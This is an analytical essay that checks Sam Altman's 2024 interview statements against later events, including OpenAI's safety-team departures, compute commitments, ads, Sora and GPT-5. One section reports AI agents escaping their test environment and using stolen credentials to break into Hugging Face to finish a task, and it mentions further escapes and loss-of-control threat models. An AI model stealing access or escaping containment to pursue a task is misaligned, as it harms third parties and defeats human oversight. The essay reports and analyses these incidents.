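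At the time, OpenAI had one team, called Superalignment, working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI launched the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In mid-May 2024, two months after Altman told Fridman he hoped to work with Sutskever for the rest of his career, Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members across the company.

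Leike explained his reasons publicly a few days later, and Mowshowitz discussed them with host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*. As Mowshowitz put it, Leike complained that new products had taken priority over safety culture for years, and that his team had struggled in recent months to get the computing power it needed. Press reports added that the team had asked for only a fraction of its promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused. A four-year promise is hard to break outright in ten months, but refusing even these smaller requests is hard to reconcile with it.

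Mowshowitz argued that the promise had been modest. He expected OpenAI to have ten times as much computing power within two years, which would make a fifth of the 2023 amount only 2% of the total. Labenz thought it strange that the company would let people like Leike leave over a few percentage points. Mowshowitz replied that computing power was the final grievance. Sutskever's allies had been losing influence inside the company since the board crisis, and the company lost more trust with each departure.

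Mowshowitz also revised his answer to the question of what Sutskever had seen. In March he had read Altman's careful words as a hint at something alarming. In May he said that what Sutskever and Leike saw was "a company that's not committed to safety". He inferred from Leike's statement that nothing terrible was imminent, because Leike would otherwise have said so, and he took the worry to be about where the company was heading. He concluded that, barring evidence to the contrary, people should now assume that OpenAI was an ordinary fast-moving start-up that did not take the safety problem seriously.

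That judgement is harsher than anything in Mowshowitz's notes on the interview, and it rests on better evidence, since Leike had run the team and had little to gain, and may have had something to lose, by attacking his former employer. Mowshowitz discussed reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox that departing employees had to promise never to disparage OpenAI or forfeit equity they had already earned, so the silence of those who left earlier was weak evidence that they had been content. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the reports.

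Altman's "whole company" remark looks different after this, because a company that treats safety as everyone's work can close its specialist team and say that it has spread the expertise. That may even be true for testing the next product, but it is less plausible for research into systems that don't exist yet, because no product group has a reason to use its computing power for that research. Altman replied to Leike that there was a lot more to do and that OpenAI would do it. Mowshowitz called this basically the best possible thing to say, "but then you're on the hook for doing it."

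### What Altman said in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve in Washington that three kinds of AI disaster frightened him. In the first, an enemy gets superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before anyone else and uses it. The second is the loss of control familiar from science fiction, in which a machine resists being switched off. He said this worried him less than the first. In the third, without any enemy or rebellion, AI systems become so much cleverer than people, and so much a part of society, that even a president can do no better than follow advice he doesn't understand. This is close to the undramatic loss of control that Mowshowitz had found missing from the discussion in 2024.

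In the same week Altman appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, which has a far larger audience. In *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, a scathing response, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman's strategy was to act as if the biggest risks "flat out don't exist", and that this kept Von, a curious and engaging host, from noticing them. If Mowshowitz is right, the Von interview supports his complaint about candour more strongly than the "theatrical risk" remark did, because with Fridman, Altman at least named the danger before playing it down.

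Fridman had asked about an AI escaping its box, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information that would help them finish a task. By November, California's attorney general was seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to prevent such escapes, citing at least 80 incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

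On The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Labenz asked Mowshowitz whether the Hugging Face break-in showed recklessness or something frightening about the technology. Labenz pointed out that the less reckless OpenAI had been, the scarier the result was. Mowshowitz answered "both, and be grateful". He said the company's incompetence had exposed the failure in an easy, preventable form, but had also given everyone else an excuse to blame the incompetence and learn nothing.

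Altman's example of a theatrical risk was an AI escaping its box. When this later happened, it looked like a security failure in the middle of a routine test, which casts doubt on "theatrical risk" as a category. It doesn't prove that he ranked his worries wrongly in March 2024, when no model could have escaped in this way.

Altman's public statements later changed considerably. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that "we need to pace the frontier". He also told the UN Security Council that developers should not train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports both remarks and cites the Washington Post's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic had still kept releasing more advanced models. In November he told The New York Times that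 control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that people in Silicon Valley were increasingly contemplating or even advocating a handover. According to EconoTimes, he and Brockman both thought a handover was a "terrible idea" but disagreed about the risks and how to prevent it.

These statements are consistent with the 2024 interview, in which Altman told Fridman that loss of control might become his top worry again. He hasn't revisited, in any of them, his remark that the researchers who first worried about it had got hung up.

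### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies a week later, the three denied mishandling anything. They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

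Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

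OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan notes that OpenAI did not say what the three had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee assigned to brief an outside investigator can still share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against employees who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages. Either way, if safety is to be the whole company's work, the remaining employees need to know what they may tell the evaluators their company has invited in, and OpenAI's public explanation was too vague to make this clear.

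### The proposal of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

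They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions, and OpenAI regards it as its nearest equivalent to an IQ score for models. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Balesni had been working on commitments to preserve that ability when OpenAI dismissed him.

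One sentence of the proposal reads almost like a reply to Altman's 2024 remarks. He and Brockman wrote that even if developers build "perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This describes a loss of control in which the AI neither escapes nor turns hostile. They also addressed the competitive pressure that had worried Mowshowitz, arguing that without shared rules, cautious companies will be left behind.

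Frank Landymore was unimpressed, joking in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". But the new proposal commits OpenAI to nothing until its rivals agree. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, whatever the others did.

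Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A competitor would have to rely on those details before it dared to slow down.

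## Altman's statements on compute, Sora and GPT-5

Altman spent much of the interview on OpenAI's products and plans, and most of what he said about them can now be checked against later events. A statement counts against his candour only if it gave listeners a false picture when he made it. Where later events contradict him, he may have forecast badly, or the company may have changed its plans.

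### Seven trillion dollars

Fridman told Altman that he had "tweeted about needing $7 trillion". Altman denied it, saying, "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion,' blah blah blah." When Fridman reminded him of a post joking that it might as well be eight, Altman replied, "I meme once there's misinformation out in the world." Zvi Mowshowitz notes without further comment that Altman denied the tweet and called it misinformation, though Mowshowitz had discussed the plan in his newsletter the month before.

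The $7 trillion figure came from a Wall Street Journal report of 8 February 2024. According to Fortune's (2024) account of that report, Altman wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a project in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build chip factories together. According to a second Fortune (2024) article, $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Altman didn't correct the figure in public. He told critics that "you can grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why OpenAI would fail. On 21 February, he dodged an onstage interviewer's question about the $7 trillion, according to Liedtke (2024) in *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*. He said the "kernel of truth" was that the world would need many more AI chips, but "We are not in a place where we have numbers yet."

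Altman did have a number, $7 trillion. A week after the Journal's report, The Information reported that he had privately described it as the total that everyone in such a venture would have to invest over some years, in land and power for data centres as well as in making chips. In September 2024 The New York Times described his visit, early in his fundraising, to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to the article, which a user reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, he told TSMC executives that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years and 36 new plants, and they found this so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro".

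Altman's denial is true as worded, since he wasn't trying to raise $7 trillion for OpenAI. But Fridman had said "needing", which by both accounts is what Altman had been telling people. He denied a claim Fridman hadn't made, then used the word "misinformation" in a way that seemed to cover the whole story. The Times relied on two unnamed people who had been briefed on the TSMC conversation, so its details may be wrong, but two news organisations separately traced the number to Altman and gave it the same meaning. Of his statements to Fridman about OpenAI's business, this is the clearest case of one that was misleading when he made it.

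### Why he thought the world would want so much

After disowning the figure, Altman defended the idea behind it by contrasting compute with phone chips. Perhaps six billion people own a phone and replace it every two years, he said, so the industry needs about three billion phone chips a year. Making thirty billion would not sell ten times as many phones, because most people want only one. He thought compute was more like energy, because demand for it can only be discussed at a given price. If AI is very cheap, he will have it read his email all day, suggest things to think about and work on curing cancer. If it is expensive, he will use it only to work on curing cancer.

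Mowshowitz summarises this as a demand curve that "can go out infinitely far" when prices are low enough, a bit stronger than Altman's own claim. It is a good argument that people will use more compute as it gets cheaper, but it doesn't show that they will spend more on it, which anyone financing a chip factory needs to know. If the price falls by 90% and use rises fivefold, total spending halves. Energy is also an awkward comparison, because economists generally find that energy use responds rather weakly to price.

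So far, spending has grown even though the price of any given level of AI ability has dropped steeply. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and projected roughly $36 billion for 2026. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that an unnamed source told The New York Times in September 2026 that OpenAI was still very short of compute. They also report that Nvidia's chief executive put supply at only about 70% of demand. Altman's forecast has held up well, though AI companies are buying much of this compute with investors' money, so their orders are partly a bet on future customer demand.

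### What OpenAI has signed up for

The size of OpenAI's own commitments depends on who is counting and what they include:

- In November 2025 the company had committed $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure, according to Fortune (2025). Altman said this covered about eight years.
- In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower target of around $600 billion by 2030. By July it had raised this to $750 billion, as Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports.
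- A company presentation from the same month put the bill at about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that this figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may be a matter of definition.
- In November 2026 an investors' tracker counted $730.4 billion in signed contracts at face value, mostly without published cancellation terms (AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026)).
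- An analyst at the research firm Bernstein reckoned the same month that the contracts OpenAI has disclosed would cost it $614 billion by 2030, if every data centre opens on time. The yearly bill would peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

The biggest suppliers are Oracle, with about $300 billion, and Microsoft, with $250 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

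All the contracts on the AIStockWire list, from every buyer, add up to $1.57 trillion, far short of $7 trillion. But Altman's figure included chip factories and covered many years of spending, and the gap is smaller than the executives in Taiwan would have guessed. By August 2025 he no longer treated such numbers as a joke, and he told reporters over dinner that OpenAI itself would spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, according to Fortune (2025).

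### Paying for it without advertisements

Altman told Fridman, "I kind of hate ads just as an aesthetic choice." He liked that people paid for ChatGPT and knew that advertisers weren't influencing the answers. Asked whether this could last, he said he thought OpenAI could have a great business that paid for its compute without ads. He didn't rule ads out, saying only that he had "a bias against them", and Mowshowitz approved of that bias.

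In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that ads would be a last resort. OpenAI announced them on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States that February, for users of ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what ChatGPT says. Those promises at least address the "dystopic" case Altman had described, where a user asks a question and gets a sales pitch.

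Altman had allowed for this change of plan, but it undercuts another of his answers. When Fridman asked what the "Open" in OpenAI stood for, Altman pointed to the free version, said it carried no ads, and called this part of the mission.

His forecast about the business has been less accurate. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Investors have to cover the difference, and they put in another $110 billion in a round that OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Altman never said how much compute he had in mind, and a business that could cover OpenAI's needs in March 2024 would cover very little of them now.

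### Sora and the world model

Sora, which OpenAI had unveiled a month before the interview, made short videos from written descriptions. Fridman asked Altman what it understood about the world. Researchers disagree about whether such systems build a "world model", an internal representation of objects and how they behave, or only reproduce the look of the videos they were trained on. Mowshowitz put Altman "on Team World Model".

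Mowshowitz's label is only roughly right, because it hides how careful Altman was. Altman did say that these models understand more than most people give them credit for, and that the approach would go "surprisingly far". He was impressed that when a person walked in front of an object, the object was still there afterwards. But when Fridman suggested that Sora must therefore be modelling three-dimensional physics, Altman replied that it was "doing something to deal with occlusions really well", and that crediting it with a great 3D model of the world was "a little bit more of a stretch". He also mentioned cats that sprouted extra limbs. He was being more careful than OpenAI's researchers, whose technical report on Sora was titled *Video generation models as world simulators*.

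The caution was sensible. In November 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether video models learn physical laws in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained models on simulated balls that rolled, fell and collided according to simple laws. The models predicted motion almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes resembled those in training, and larger models did better. Outside that range they failed, and making them bigger didn't help much. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching it by colour first, then size, speed and shape. The result shows that a model can produce convincing video without learning the physical law behind it, but these models were much smaller than Sora, so it doesn't settle what Sora had learned.

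### Fair use, consent and payment

Fridman then asked whether training AI on copyrighted work is, or should be, fair use, the American legal doctrine that lets people use such work in some circumstances without permission or payment. Altman said "the question behind that question" was whether people who create valuable data deserve to be compensated, and that he thought they did. He said that if he were an artist, he would want to be able to stop people generating art in his style, and to have some way of earning money if they did. "The model changes but people have got to get paid," he said.

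Mowshowitz reports all this accurately but doesn't comment on the change of question, which deserves comment. If training is fair use, OpenAI owes artists nothing and any payment is voluntary. In January 2024, in response to a lawsuit by The New York Times, OpenAI had publicly stated that training on material from the open internet is fair use. Altman skipped that question, on which his company disagreed with many artists, and answered one on which he could agree with them. He then moved from training data to the style of a model's output, which copyright doesn't generally protect. Nothing he said was false, but a listener who didn't know about the lawsuit would have come away with the wrong idea of OpenAI's position.

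OpenAI's record on consent is mixed. Its image generator already refused to make pictures in the style of a living artist, which is close to what Altman said he would want. In May 2024 the company announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say whether it could train on their work. It promised the tool by 2025 but had not released it by the end of that year. In March 2025 users of ChatGPT's new image generator posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and Altman made one his profile photo. OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles".

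OpenAI released Sora to subscribers in December 2024, followed on 30 September 2025 by a much better version, Sora 2, with a social media app. Copyright owners had to object if they didn't want their characters used. Videos of famous cartoon characters appeared at once, and within four days Altman wrote that owners would get control closer to opting in and that OpenAI would try to share revenue with them. That December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Large companies with lawyers had obtained terms, but the artist in Altman's example, who wants to be paid when someone borrows his style, still had none.

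In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal lapsed. The company cited growing demand for compute and said the Sora researchers would continue working on world simulation for robotics. Altman had told Fridman that OpenAI had to make Sora efficient enough to run at the scale people would want before releasing it. Mowshowitz gave this point half a line, but it turned out to matter more to Sora's future than deepfakes or copyright did.

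### "I don't know, that's the honest answer"

When Fridman asked when GPT-5 was coming out, Altman said, "I don't know. That's the honest answer." Mowshowitz wrote that the second sentence made him believe Altman more. He then asked, "How much not knowing is required to say you do not know?" and said he didn't know the answer.

Nobody running a large project knows its release date for certain, so an executive can say "I don't know" without lying, whether he is 80% sure of a summer launch or has no idea if the project will work. A fair test of such an answer is whether listeners would feel cheated if they later learned what the speaker had really expected. Fridman clearly wanted to know the year, since he immediately asked Altman to blink twice if the launch would be that year.

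Altman probably did have some expectation of when GPT-5 would come out. Within days of the interview, Business Insider reported that OpenAI was likely to release it around the middle of 2024, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that Microsoft had expected it around then. But on 28 May 2024 OpenAI said that it had only "recently begun training its next frontier model". According to the Journal, the project, known internally as Orion, then went through at least two long training runs that produced less than the researchers had hoped for. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, almost seventeen months after the interview. If Altman had given Fridman his best guess, he would probably have misled people more than he did by saying he didn't know.

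Altman also hedged about the name, referring to "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that", or one a little worse than people would expect. OpenAI did use a different name when it released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, though the hedge had sounded evasive.

Altman made one firm promise, that OpenAI would release "an amazing new model this year", though he didn't yet know its name. Mowshowitz thought Altman was hardly likely to be choosing between "4.5" and "5", given how big a step he expected GPT-5 to be, and guessed that the model was "something else". He was right, as OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation, in May 2024 and a preview of o1, the first of a new line of models, in September. Either could be the model Altman meant, but o1 better fits his uncertainty about the name.

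### Thinking longer, and Q*

The new feature of o1 was that it worked through a problem at length before answering. Altman had described this to Fridman six months earlier. He said an AI should be able to "think harder about a harder problem" and answer an easy one quickly, so proving Fermat's Last Theorem ought to take more compute than giving today's date. This reminded Fridman of Q*, the rumoured project that the press had linked to the board crisis, and he asked what it was. "We are not ready to talk about that," Altman said. He added only that OpenAI wanted its systems to reason better and hadn't "cracked the code yet".

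Mowshowitz comments on each exchange but doesn't connect them. In July 2024, Reuters reported that an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry had formerly been known as Q*, so Altman had described the idea behind Q* minutes before he declined to discuss it. The press identified o1 as the project's result. OpenAI said o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had "cracked the code" by March, but Altman was at least open about keeping something back, whereas he gave no such warning about the $7 trillion.

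### The size of the step

Altman told Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks". He meant that people would soon see it the way they saw GPT-3, and he expected the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 thought the improvement was smaller than he had predicted.

Test scores support his forecast better. No single test suits all three models, because one that GPT-3 could attempt was too easy for GPT-5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that skilled people struggle to answer even with the internet, GPT-4 scored about 36% and GPT-5 about 86%. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The research group Epoch AI made a broader comparison in August 2025 and concluded that both steps, from GPT-3 to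 GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, were major leaps. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so nobody can show that the steps were equal, but the forecast was roughly right.

In his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander tried to make sense of the $7 trillion in February 2024. He calculated that each GPT had cost 25 to 100 times as much to train as the one before. At that rate, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 $2 trillion. He added that OpenAI might give the next number to a model that wasn't a full generation ahead. GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, and much of the improvement came from teaching the model to reason.

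### Releasing models gradually

Users were disappointed partly because OpenAI released its models gradually. Altman told Fridman that the company practised this "iterative deployment" to give people and institutions time to adapt, because "AI and surprise don't go together". If people still felt sudden leaps, he said, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release GPT-5 differently. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI might as well release GPT-5 in smaller steps by now. But he said the policy had made everyone pay attention, which he called "a double edged sword", presumably because that included investors and rivals.

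OpenAI did take smaller steps. By the time GPT-5 arrived, people had been using o1 and its successor o3 for months, so they compared it with those models rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023. But OpenAI changed the product abruptly, removing the older models from ChatGPT overnight. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested until the company brought it back for paying customers. A week later, the headline of Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) called the launch a "mess". OpenAI has since numbered its models in tenths, with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 a month later, much as Fridman had joked that it should.

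### When AGI would arrive

Altman said he used to love speculating about the date of AGI but now found the question badly formed, because people mean such different things by "AGI". To avoid dodging the question, he forecast that by the end of the decade, and possibly sooner, there would be "quite capable systems" that make people say "Wow, that's really remarkable." Mowshowitz answered, "Well, yes, of course, that seems like a given?" Plenty of people were already calling GPT-4 remarkable.

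Altman gave a more useful test a little later. He said it would be "a huge deal" when a system could significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery in the world, though he wasn't sure this was the right definition of AGI. This has happened in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture that had stood for 80 years, and by the autumn AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. The effect on the rest of science is harder to measure, because a new drug or material must be tested in the laboratory, whereas a mathematician can check a proof as soon as it is written. Altman also told Fridman that the first AGI would probably not be able to explain the grand unified theory of physics, or even say whether one exists.
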